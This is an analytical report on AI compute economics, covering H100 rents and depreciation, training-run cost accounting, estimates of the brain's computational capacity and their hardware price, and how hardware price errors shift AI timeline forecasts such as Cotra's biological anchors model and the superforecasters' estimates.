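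At the March 2026 rent of $2.35 an hour, an H100 earned about $16,000 a year after those expenses. That would repay $44,200 of equipment in less than three years, before financing costs. At the October 2025 rent, repayment would take more than four years.

Jarc calls the continued demand for H100s misleading because a few companies use investors' money to sell computing below cost. But Nishball and colleagues later estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on serving its models rose from 38% to more than 70% during 2026, so its customers were paying more than the cost of the computation they used. However, that margin excludes the cost of training new models. Investors may still be financing that training, and demand could fall if they stopped.

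Scarcity also keeps old chips in use longer. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, warns that their continued use doesn't prove a depreciation schedule right, because different ways of valuing the chips give different answers. For example, the exit value is what a buyer would pay for the chip today, and the replacement value is the cost of buying the same computing capability new.

The H100's replacement value is well below its resale value. Because a GB300 offers 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar, $11,300 would buy the same performance as a $26,000 H100. At 8-bit precision, where the GB300's advantage is about 1.5-fold, it would take $17,300. By replacement value, the H100 has therefore lost between a third and more than half of its value. But the asking price for a refurbished server was only about 14% below the estimated price of a new one. Buyers of used servers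 may be paying extra for immediate availability, and that premium would disappear if newer chips became plentiful.

Better software can also extend a chip's useful life, as Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has argued. Nishball and colleagues report that three software improvements raised a model's output on one B300 from about 1,000 to 14,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. Such improvements help an old chip stay useful only if they also work on that chip.

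A useful life of four years is a cautious assumption for a forecast, and six is plausible if the shortage continues. The one-to-two-year estimate already looks wrong for the H100. But shortages have lasted for much of the H100's time on the market, so its record may be a poor guide to chips that companies buy just before a glut.

### What does a training run cost?

A company can train a model in three months on chips that will last for years, so the share of their cost assigned to that model depends on the accounting method. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost $800 million to buy, while the training run itself cost $40 million.

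They call the smaller figure an amortised cost. It counts the value the hardware loses during training, plus electricity. They assume that better chips reduce the value of existing ones by a factor of 10^0.14, or 1.38, each year, which is a loss of 28%. The calculation has two steps:

value at start = purchase cost ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the hardware became available)

amortised cost ≈ value at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

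A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. When training starts, the hardware is losing value at a yearly rate of 0.14 × ln 10, or about 0.32. Applying this rate to the whole run slightly overstates the loss if training is long, but the difference is small over a few months.

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days, starting a year after the hardware became available. The run uses 21.6 million chip-hours and performs about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Equipment that cost $44,200 per GPU is worth about $32,000 per GPU when training starts, and that value falls by $1.18 an hour.

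| Method | Cost of the run |
|---|---|
| Purchase price of all equipment | $442 million |
| Amortised cost and electricity | $28 million |
| Full ownership cost, four-year life | $46 million |
| One-year rent at $2.35 an hour | $51 million |

In this example, rent is 1.8 times the amortised cost. Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on cloud prices were, on average, about twice as high as those based on amortised cost. They prefer amortised cost for the largest models because the developers usually own their chips or negotiate private deals. But their method omits finance, buildings and data-centre staff, which an owner also pays for and which account for much of the gap in this example.

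Published information about two models allows a rough check of Cottier and colleagues' method. For OPT-175B, a language model from Meta, the development team reported a rate that implies a total cost of $1.98 million, while the method gives $1.5 million at cloud prices and $0.7 million amortised. For BLOOM, a model from an international research project, the grant and the final run's share of the project's energy use imply a cost of about $1.2 million. That falls between the cloud estimate of $2 million and the amortised estimate of $0.8 to $0.9 million. The amortised estimate was too low in both cases, though Cottier and colleagues claim only that it is generally within a factor of three or four of the actual cost for models trained on GPUs.

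The choice of method has little effect on the trend. The cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 when measured by amortised cost, and 2.5-fold when measured by either cloud rent or purchase price. The amortised trend, starting from GPT-4's $40 million, reaches about $1 billion at the start of 2027. These figures cover only the final run. Experiments and failed attempts typically bring the total computation to 2.2 times that of the final run, within a range of 1.2 to 4 times. Research staff account for 29% to 49% of the full development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail.

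The three costs suit different decisions. A company that wants to own its training cluster has to raise the money for the purchase price, while one without chips can pay rent instead. Amortised cost suits an owner in a normal market, but it can mislead in a shortage. If an H100 gained value over the past year, as Zuckerberg said, its owner lost nothing to depreciation by training on it that year. The owner still gave up the rent another company would have paid, which was the larger cost in 2026.

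## What does it cost to match the brain's computation?

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at its 16-bit peak. Researchers often give the same number for brain-scale compute, a computing rate high enough to do the tasks a human brain does. If they are right, brain-scale hardware costs about $26,000 to buy, or about $2.40 an hour to rent at the March 2026 price. But estimates of brain-scale compute vary far more than chip prices do, and a high computing rate alone would not make a program as capable as a brain.

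### Moravec's retina

One of the best-known estimates comes from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, chose it because robot vision programs already did something similar. He assumed that the retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points, and detects edges and motion. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

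10 images per second × 10^6 detections × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second

Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 10^14 instructions per second, because the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. He expected a computer that fast to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

The result depends heavily on how the retina is scaled up to the whole brain. Moravec scaled by volume, but scaling by his own neuron counts, 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, gives only 10^12 instructions per second. He checked his volume-based estimate against Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with a speed equivalent to 3 × 10^12 instructions per second. The two figures are consistent if Kasparov could apply one thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, which Moravec thought plausible but didn't measure.

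Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, converted Moravec's figure from instructions per second to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, using the typical relationship between the two in real computers. At the H100's 16-bit peak, that speed cost about $800 in 2025, so Moravec's price forecast was right by this measure, although the $800 is for 3% of a chip, which can't be bought separately. On the H100's ordinary 32-bit cores, the same speed cost about $12,000.

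### What "equivalent to the brain" can mean

The most detailed study of the question is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can. He doesn't try to find the minimum, and he warns that the number of FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain has no single meaning.

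He compares the problem to building a bridge. If an existing bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 bricks are enough to build a bridge, but a better design might use fewer. If the existing bridge is made of steel, it has no clear equivalent in bricks.

The brain's equivalent in FLOP/s could mean the least computation that could do the same tasks by any method. It could also mean the computation used by a program that works the way the brain does, in which case the answer depends on how close the resemblance has to be. A third possible meaning is the computation used by a program that engineers could realistically find through training, which could be much less efficient than the best possible program. Other definitions treat the brain as if it were a manufactured computer with a speed rating, and Carlsmith argues that these either reduce to one of the other meanings or raise new problems.

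### From spikes to FLOP/s

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's signals. Neurons send each other electrical pulses, called spikes, through junctions called synapses. A process inside a neuron can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals that the neuron sends, so a model that gets the signals right can leave out much of the underlying chemistry. The main calculation is:

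FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

Low estimate: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s

High estimate: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

Carlsmith uses a lower firing rate than many earlier studies assumed, based partly on the brain's energy use. According to one study he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Some earlier estimates used about 100 spikes per second, which makes the result at least a hundred times as high.

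The simplest model needs only one FLOP per spike, to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. The allowance of 100 FLOP covers more complicated models, including one that needs about 40 FLOP to track how the signal rises and fades.

A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. This may take a calculation at least once every millisecond, even when no spikes arrive. Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons, which again gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks learning probably fits within the same range, though he is quite unsure. He expects the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread widely between cells, to add little because they are slower, rarer or less precise.

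The arithmetic assumes that a synapse needs no computation until a spike arrives. If a program updated every synapse each millisecond, it would perform 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, each of which might take several FLOP. But neurons are noisy and often redundant, so a program might not need to model each one. Carlsmith finds the arguments for numbers below his range more convincing than those for numbers above it.

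### Carlsmith's other methods

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, summarises the results of all four methods.

| Method | Evidence | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes, synapses and neuron models | 10^13–10^17 |
| Functional | Moravec's retina estimate, scaled in several ways | 10^12–10^15 (calculations per second) |
| Functional | Neural networks that predict the retina's signals | 10^16–10^20 |
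| Functional | Image recognition and the visual cortex | 10^13–3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | Energy needed to erase information | About 7 × 10^21 at most, for standard FLOP |
| Communication | Comparison with one GPU | 10^14 or less |
| Communication | Comparison with supercomputers | 10^16–3 × 10^17 |

The functional method estimates the computation needed to imitate one part of the brain, then scales that up to the whole brain, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith objects that the retina does more than detect edges and motion; for example, it also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's signals more fully need far more computation than Moravec allowed, but they may use more than the task requires.

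For the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes images, Carlsmith starts with an image-recognition network that uses 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so keeping up with them takes 10^10 FLOP/s. His middle estimate assumes that fully human performance needs 100 times as much computation and that the task occupies 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity:

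10^10 × 100 ÷ (0.001 to 0.0001) = 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s

He calls these assumptions "very made-up", so the result is only weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't far too low.

The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. At that minimum, a computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform about 7 × 10^21 standard FLOP/s. Matching the brain could take more than this, because the brain may compute in ways that erase few bits. But several experts told Carlsmith they were confident that the true requirement was far lower.

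The communication method infers the brain's computing power from how much information it moves around. Its two estimates differ by a factor of at least 100, and Carlsmith didn't check either in detail.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at less than 10%. These are personal judgements on a question that neuroscientists haven't settled. Carlsmith trained in philosophy, and he acknowledges that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low numbers.

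### Estimates since 2020

Later work has mostly moved the central estimate up without narrowing the range. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts with Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s and raises it by one to two orders of magnitude because the brain is so efficient. The result is 10^24 FLOP a year, or about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, uncertain by a factor of 100 in each direction. The adjustment makes sense for predicting what real software will need, since Carlsmith's figure assumes that someone has found suitable software.

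*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain's computation, within a range of 10^15 to 10^17. It treats the number as a convenient unit and doesn't claim that a computer of that speed would reproduce a human mind.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a much higher range, 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 64-bit precision. These limits match 86 billion neurons that each fire 1,000 to 2,000 times a second and need 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per spike. That firing rate is the fastest a neuron could reach, and is at least a thousand times Carlsmith's average rate. At one spike per second, the same calculation gives roughly 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range.

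Copying a brain's internal workings may take much more computation than matching its abilities. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and cite an earlier range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s. In their own simplified scenarios, simulating a human brain takes a large cluster of GPUs. They find that computing only when spikes arrive, as Carlsmith's arithmetic assumes, would reduce the requirement by a couple of orders of magnitude, but few GPU programs for simulating neurons can do this yet.

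### The price of brain-scale compute

The table shows the cost of matching the bottom, middle and top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, based on the H100's dense 16-bit peak. It uses the 2025 reference price of $26,000, the one-year rental rate of $2.35 an hour in March 2026, and Raymond James's production-cost estimate of $3,320.

| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | H100s at peak speed | Purchase price | Rent per hour | Production cost |
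|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.01 | $260 | $0.02 | $34 |
| 10^15 | 1 | $26,000 | $2.40 | $3,400 |
| 10^17 | 101 | $2.6 million | $240 | $340,000 |

These figures are for chips that always run at peak speed. At one-third utilisation, every figure triples, so 10^15 FLOP/s costs about $79,000 to buy, $7.10 an hour to rent or $10,000 to produce. Shiller (2026) notes in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* that estimates of the number of digital minds based on counting operations also depend heavily on utilisation.

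Removing Nvidia's margin would cut the estimated cost of brain-scale compute by a factor of about eight, while lowering the estimate of the compute required from 10^17 to 10^13 FLOP/s would cut it by a factor of ten thousand. Even a tenfold reduction in the compute required, from 10^15 to 10^14 FLOP/s, would lower the cost more than removing the margin. The margin matters even less for an owner who also pays for a building and electricity.

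Reaching 10^21 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is probably more than enough, would take about a million H100s. They would cost $26 billion to buy, or $2.4 million an hour to rent if that many were available.

Grace compared hardware with a worker who costs $100 an hour. At one-third utilisation, $100 an hour now rents about 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. If matching the brain's computation takes 10^15 FLOP/s, the hardware costs much less than the worker, but if it takes 10^17, the hardware costs about seven times as much.

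### How far has the price fallen?

AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) put the price of hardware at $3 × 10^-9 per FLOP/s, or about $3 million for 10^15 FLOP/s. AI Impacts used a range of 10^13.5 to 10^25 FLOP/s for the brain, so its price for matching hardware ran from $100,000 to $3 × 10^16. In 2020, Carlsmith cited Nvidia's V100, which cost about $10,000 and performed up to about 10^14 FLOP/s. Ten of them would have supplied up to about 10^15 FLOP/s for about $100,000.

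The price fell about 114-fold, from $3 million in 2015 to $26,000 in 2025, which means compute per dollar grew 61% a year. But the three prices are not for the same kind of operation. Carlsmith's V100 figure and the H100 figure are for 16-bit operations on tensor cores. AI Impacts doesn't give a precision, but its figure is probably for 32-bit or 64-bit operations, because Nvidia had not yet added 16-bit hardware or tensor cores to its data-centre chips in 2015. The last column of the table is for 32-bit operations, on the assumption that AI Impacts used that precision, and is based on the speeds of the Nvidia chips' ordinary cores. The V100's ordinary cores perform about 15 trillion operations per second.

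| Year | Hardware | Price of 10^15 FLOP/s as usually quoted | Price at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | AI Impacts' general estimate | $3 million | $3 million |
| 2020 | V100 at $10,000 | $100,000 | $670,000 |
| 2025 | H100 at $26,000 | $26,000 | $390,000 |

At 32 bits, the price of compute fell only about eightfold in ten years, so compute per dollar grew by an average of 23% a year. The other factor of 15 comes from the switch to 16-bit tensor cores. If AI Impacts counted 64-bit operations, the fall is about the same, because the H100's peak is 67 trillion operations per second at both 32 and 64 bits.

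The lower precision is probably acceptable for Carlsmith's estimate. The studies he cites suggest that a synapse's strength carries between a fraction of a bit and about five bits of information, and he guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough. At the H100's 8-bit rate, 10^15 operations per second cost about $13,000. The larger fall in price therefore applies to a brain-like program that consists mostly of matrix multiplication. The 32-bit price is a better guide for a program that follows individual spikes, because it might not be able to use tensor cores well.

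### Memory and communication

An H100 may match the brain's speed, but it has far less memory. Moravec assumed one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, or 100 terabytes, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates ten times as much. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so holding 100 terabytes would take 1,250 H100s, costing about $33 million. Holding 1,000 terabytes would cost about $325 million.

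AI Impacts estimated in 2015 that enough storage for the brain's contents would cost $300 to $3,000, but that was the price of secondary storage, which is much slower than GPU memory. In the middle of Carlsmith's range, a program that reads one byte each time a spike passes through a synapse would read about 10^14 bytes per second. That is the memory bandwidth of 30 H100s, which together cost about $780,000. If a program has to store and read a separate number for each synapse, memory rather than arithmetic determines the price of the hardware.

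A program that does the same tasks as the brain might need to store far fewer numbers than the brain has synapses. Several copies of a program can also share the memory that holds those numbers. A comment under *brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that about 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 copies of one brain-sized network. That works out to about one GPU per copy, but only for someone who wants 1,000 copies. Each copy would also need its own memory for its current activity and anything it learned separately.

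The chips in such a cluster have to exchange signals quickly. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* measures this in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a supercomputer benchmark that counts how many links in a large network a machine can follow each second. For the brain, AI Impacts treats each spike that passes through a synapse as one traversed edge:

(1.8 to 3.2) × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second ≈ 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

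At 2015 prices, a computer with that much communication capacity would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. That is at least 67 times the cost of 10^15 FLOP/s, which was about $70 an hour on AI Impacts' figures.

The estimate leaves out communication within neurons, which could make it too low. But the benchmark uses random networks, which are especially hard for a computer to follow, and the brain may have more short connections than those networks do. A machine designed for the brain's pattern of connections might therefore be cheaper.

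AI Impacts guessed that the price of communication would fall tenfold every four years. At that rate, the cost would have fallen to about $15 to $540 an hour by 2025. That guess may be too optimistic, since Zanichelli and colleagues report that the bandwidth of links between chips has grown only 1.4-fold every two years, compared with threefold for peak speed. They now consider memory capacity and communication between chips the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains.

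### Software and training

Having hardware fast enough to run a mind doesn't mean having the software to do it. When the H100 shipped in 2022, one chip could perform 10^15 operations per second, but its owners had no software that could do everything a person can.

Researchers disagree about how much the missing software matters. Grace describes two extremes. At one, the brain uses simple methods, and human-level AI arrives soon after the hardware becomes affordable. At the other, the brain depends on undiscovered methods, and extra hardware is a poor substitute for them. The first view becomes less likely if human-level AI still hasn't arrived years after brain-scale hardware becomes cheap, but this is hard to test while estimates of brain-scale compute differ ten-thousandfold.

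Simulating a nervous system can be difficult even with sufficient hardware, as with the roundworm *C. elegans*. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a modern GPU could run a simulation of its nervous system. Their report describes models that reproduce particular behaviours, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations. The map shows which neurons connect, but researchers also need to know how strongly each one affects the others and how those effects change.

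Developers can get around some of this ignorance by training a program instead of copying a brain, but training takes much more computation than running the result. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. The ratio varies between programs, and a developer can spread the cost of training over every later use. Zanichelli and colleagues leave the computation needed to fit a brain model to data out of their estimates because they found no reliable general figures for it. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used his brain estimates to work out how much computation it might take to train an AI system with human abilities.

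## How far do price distortions shift AI forecasts?

An eightfold error in the price of hardware, roughly the effect of Nvidia's margin on the H100, can shift a forecast by twelve years or by less than one, depending on how fast spending grows and algorithms improve alongside the hardware. Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", for several years the standard AI forecast based on computing power, is a good test case because some of its hardware figures can now be compared with actual prices.

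### Hardware prices in Cotra's model

Unlike Moravec, who compared computers with the brain's running speed, Cotra based her forecast on the computation needed for training, a change that *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes in its history of the method. She then asked when a company or government could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. As *Transformative AI and Compute* explains, she multiplied three forecasts:

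effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic progress

The model includes algorithmic progress because better training methods achieve the same result with fewer operations. For each year, it gives the probability that this product is at least as large as the computation required.

Cotra's forecast for 2025 was 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, up to a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per dollar. Her starting point was the rent of Nvidia's V100 in 2020, about $1 an hour, with utilisation of about one third:

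10^14 FLOP/s × 1/3 × 3,600 seconds ÷ $1 ≈ 10^17 FLOP per dollar

Cotra's forecast starts from a rental price, so it already includes the 2020 margins of Nvidia and the cloud companies. In the forecast, the price of compute halves twice by 2025, which gives 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. The ceiling is 2.5 million times that value, and steady growth would reach it in about 2078.

Cotra also expected part of the improvement to come from cheaper rather than better hardware. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists the factors behind a possible 144-fold gain in compute per dollar over about 20 years. Better transistors contribute a factor of 3, and chip designs specialised for AI a factor of 6. The remaining factor of 8 comes from three effects that each double compute per dollar once chips improve more slowly: chip companies spread research costs over more years, buyers spread the purchase price over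 more years, and production becomes larger and more specialised. Without this factor of 8, the gain is only 18-fold, and the price of compute halves every 4.8 years instead of every 2.8.

The first two effects look too large for today's market. Research is less than a tenth of Nvidia's revenue, so spreading its cost can't halve the price unless Nvidia also accepts a lower profit. Extending the H100's service life from three to six years raises the owner's FLOP per dollar by only about 50%. A large cut in Nvidia's margin could make up the difference, but Cotra's forecast would then depend on competition as well as engineering.

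### The superforecasters' estimates

In 2022, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 89 experts forecast various risks in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). One question asked for the lowest price of a billion FLOP/s, in 2021 dollars, at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which Hadshar wrote with the institute, converted the answers into FLOP per dollar, the unit Cotra uses. The superforecasters' median was 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar for 2024, with the price halving every 4.1 years until 2050.

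The superforecasters started from a higher estimate of compute per dollar than Cotra but expected slower progress. If both forecasts start in 2025, they cross in about 2030, at 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. By 2050, Cotra's forecast is 8.5 times as high as the superforecasters'.

The forecasts differ partly because the tournament question had a narrower scope. Hadshar notes that Cotra counted improvements specific to machine learning, such as lower precision, which the question didn't cover. Cotra also gave more weight to new technologies such as optical computing. Some superforecasters thought a war over Taiwan could raise prices. Some used old data and unknowingly predicted future prices above current ones.

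Hadshar put the superforecasters' estimates for hardware prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model. The probability that someone could afford to train transformative AI by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%, and the median date moved from around 2050 to around 2090. The largest cause was slower growth in spending. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years, compared with Cotra's 2.5. Hardware prices falling more slowly was also important. The superforecasters didn't endorse the model. When asked directly, they gave transformative AI a probability of only 3.75% by 2070, while the model with their inputs gives about 35%.

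*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* also put the chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic at about 80%. It expected the price of computation to halve every three to four years, close to the rate of the previous decade. A reader replied that specialised chips and lower precision would make the price fall faster for AI than for computation in general, at least for a while. The evidence so far supports the reader. The 16-bit performance per dollar of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs has doubled about every two years, faster than Cotra assumed, although much of that gain came from the one-time introduction of tensor cores.

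### Testing the forecasts against rents

At one-third utilisation, an H100 delivers about 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar at the October 2025 one-year rent of $1.70 an hour, and about 5 × 10^17 at the March 2026 rent of $2.35. These are current dollars, while Cotra used 2020 dollars and the tournament 2021 dollars. American consumer prices rose by about 25% from 2020 to late 2025 and by about 20% from 2021, so a dollar in those forecasts buys that much more computation than a current one. The table extends both forecasts from the start of 2025 to the dates of the two rents.

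| FLOP per dollar | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 rent, in 2020 dollars | 8.7 × 10^17 | 6.3 × 10^17 |
| Cotra's 2020 forecast | 5.0 × 10^17 | 5.6 × 10^17 |
| H100 rent, in 2021 dollars | 8.4 × 10^17 | 6.1 × 10^17 |
| Superforecasters' median | 8.0 × 10^17 | 8.6 × 10^17 |

Both forecasts were within a factor of two of the values implied by rental prices. In October 2025, the superforecasters' forecast was almost exactly right and Cotra's was 43% too low. By March 2026, Cotra's was only 11% too low, while the superforecasters' was about 40% too high. The chip was the same on both dates, so scarcity alone changed which forecast looked more accurate.

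Cotra's revision did worse on this test. In 2022 she multiplied her estimate of compute per dollar by almost ten, which gives 3.8 × 10^18 for 2025. According to Hadshar, she had three reasons: Nvidia's A100 was two to three times as powerful as the V100, large companies paid between a third and a half of the rental price she had used, and utilisation had risen from one third to about one half. The revised figure is more than four times the compute that a dollar bought at October 2025 rental prices, measured in 2020 dollars.

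Higher utilisation could explain a factor of 1.5 of that gap. A further 2.5-fold discount is harder to believe, because $1.70 was already a contract price, well below what casual customers paid. It would cut the rent to $0.68 an hour, less than the $0.84 an hour that an owner would pay even after buying all the equipment at production cost. Google may get a discount of that size on its own TPUs, but a company that rents H100s almost certainly can't.

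Hadshar concluded differently in 2023, using an estimate from Epoch AI, that Cotra's revised forecast was bound to prove more accurate than the superforecasters'. Changing the assumed price and utilisation is enough to reverse the ranking. An H100 bought for $26,000 and run at peak speed for four years delivers 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, more than Cotra's revised forecast. At one-third utilisation it delivers 1.6 × 10^18, and including the server, building, power and finance lowers that to about 5.6 × 10^17. A forecast can't be clearly right or wrong unless it specifies which of these costs to count.

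Cotra forecast a $1 billion training run in 2025, which at her estimate of 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar comes to 4 × 10^26 FLOP. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the leading models trained in 2024 may have used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would have cost about $500 million at late-2024 rental prices. Cotra therefore came close to the right amount of computation, partly because her overestimate of spending offset her underestimate of FLOP per dollar. The superforecasters' medians, $35 million and 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, give only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's training run in 2022.

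### From price errors to years

A price error shifts the date at which a given amount of computation becomes affordable:

shift in years = ln(price error) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

An eightfold error is three doublings, which take 7.5 years to make up if only hardware prices change and they halve every 2.5 years. The table applies the formula to four errors: the rise in the H100's one-year rent from October 2025 to March 2026, an owner's saving from buying all the equipment at production cost, the effect of removing Nvidia's company-wide margin, and the effect of removing its margin on the H100 alone.

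| Growth in available compute | Rent rise, 1.38× | Equipment at cost, 2.5× | Company-wide margin, 4× | H100 margin, 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware only, halving every 4.1 years | 1.9 years | 5.4 | 8.2 | 12.3 |
| Hardware only, halving every 2.5 years | 1.2 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Hardware only, 49% a year | 0.8 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Training compute, 4× a year | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Training compute, 5× a year | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
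| Effective compute, 10.7× a year | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Epoch AI finds that since 2020 the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Combined with the 49% annual gain in price-performance, that cost growth implies that computation grows about 5.2-fold a year, so the estimates roughly agree even though they cover different periods. On these figures, cheaper computation accounts for about a quarter of the growth in training compute, measured in doublings, and higher spending accounts for most of the rest.

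The rows for hardware alone apply to a developer with a fixed budget, such as a university. They also become more relevant once spending can't grow much faster than the economy. Cotra limits spending on a training run to 1% of the largest country's GDP, which she expects to grow by 3% a year. If algorithms halve the computation required every three years and hardware prices halve every 2.5 years, an eightfold price error at that stage shifts the forecast by about four years. The same error therefore matters more for a forecast of 2060 than for one of 2028.

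An error in the level of hardware prices affects a forecast when the forecaster converts a budget into computation, as Cotra did with her $1 billion. Someone who instead starts with the computation used in the latest training run, measured in FLOP, and extends its growth rate doesn't need to know the price level.

An error in the rate of improvement has a small effect at first, but the effect grows over time. Forecasts that assume the price of compute halves every 2.5 years and every 4.1 years differ eightfold after 19 years. The starting price matters more for a forecast of the next few years, but the rate is at least as important for one that runs to 2050.

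Price errors of these sizes are small compared with the uncertainty about how much computation transformative AI requires. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's estimates span 26 orders of magnitude, from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP. An eightfold price error is less than one of them. But the same critic objects that Cotra used a single value for each price input, so her final probabilities don't include uncertainty about prices. Replacing those values with ranges would make both very early and very late dates more likely.

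The largest known error in Cotra's inputs was in algorithmic progress, not chip prices. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds her close on spending and FLOP per dollar but far too low on algorithms. She expected training methods to become about 30% more efficient each year, while the later estimate was 200%. The difference compounds to a factor of eight in two and a half years and 65 in five. Taken together, the later estimates imply that effective compute grows 10.7 times a year instead of 3.6. A recalculation with those rates moved the expected date of human-level AI in a successor to Cotra's model from 2043 to 2030. At these growth rates, no plausible correction for Nvidia's margin could have shifted the date that far.

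A lasting slowdown in compute growth delays AI progress more than a one-time price rise. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the link between training compute and the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, then uses OpenAI's own spending forecasts to estimate the delay from slower compute growth. After a one-time price rise, compute falls below its earlier path and then grows at the same rate as before, whereas yearly price rises lengthen the delay for as long as they continue.

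### Counting chips instead of dollars

In a shortage, a forecast based on budgets can be wrong even if the forecaster knows today's price. Suppose data-centre companies have $100 billion to spend and hardware equivalent to one H100 costs $40,000. The forecast would be 2.5 million H100-equivalents. If there is only enough memory for 2 million, the companies can bid the price up to $50,000 and spend the whole budget without getting any more hardware. The forecast is then 25% too high.

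A quantity-based forecast starts with the scarcest input:

new capacity = capacity per chip × the smallest of (chips that memory allows, chips that packaging allows, chips that power allows)

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, used this approach for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*. He expected memory and packaging to limit growth in chip production. For each, he assumed that capacity would double every year but that harder manufacturing would reduce the gain to about 1.65-fold. He multiplied this by a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in performance for a given area of silicon:

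1.65 × 1.35 ≈ 2.2

At about this rate, the world's stock of AI computing power grows from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. Dean expected the supply of processor wafers to limit chip production after that, slowing its growth to about 1.25-fold a year.

Dean's production figures have held up fairly well. They imply that the capacity produced each year grows 2.2- to 2.3-fold between 2024 and 2026, while Epoch AI estimates that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects computing power by world region, also draws heavily on Dean's work and combines supply limits with announced data-centre projects.

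The number of AI chips can also be estimated from power capacity. Dean assumed that each H100-equivalent would need 700 watts of data-centre capacity in 2026, so a gigawatt would support about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the largest known data centre has 1.5 million, and the largest sites are approaching a gigawatt.

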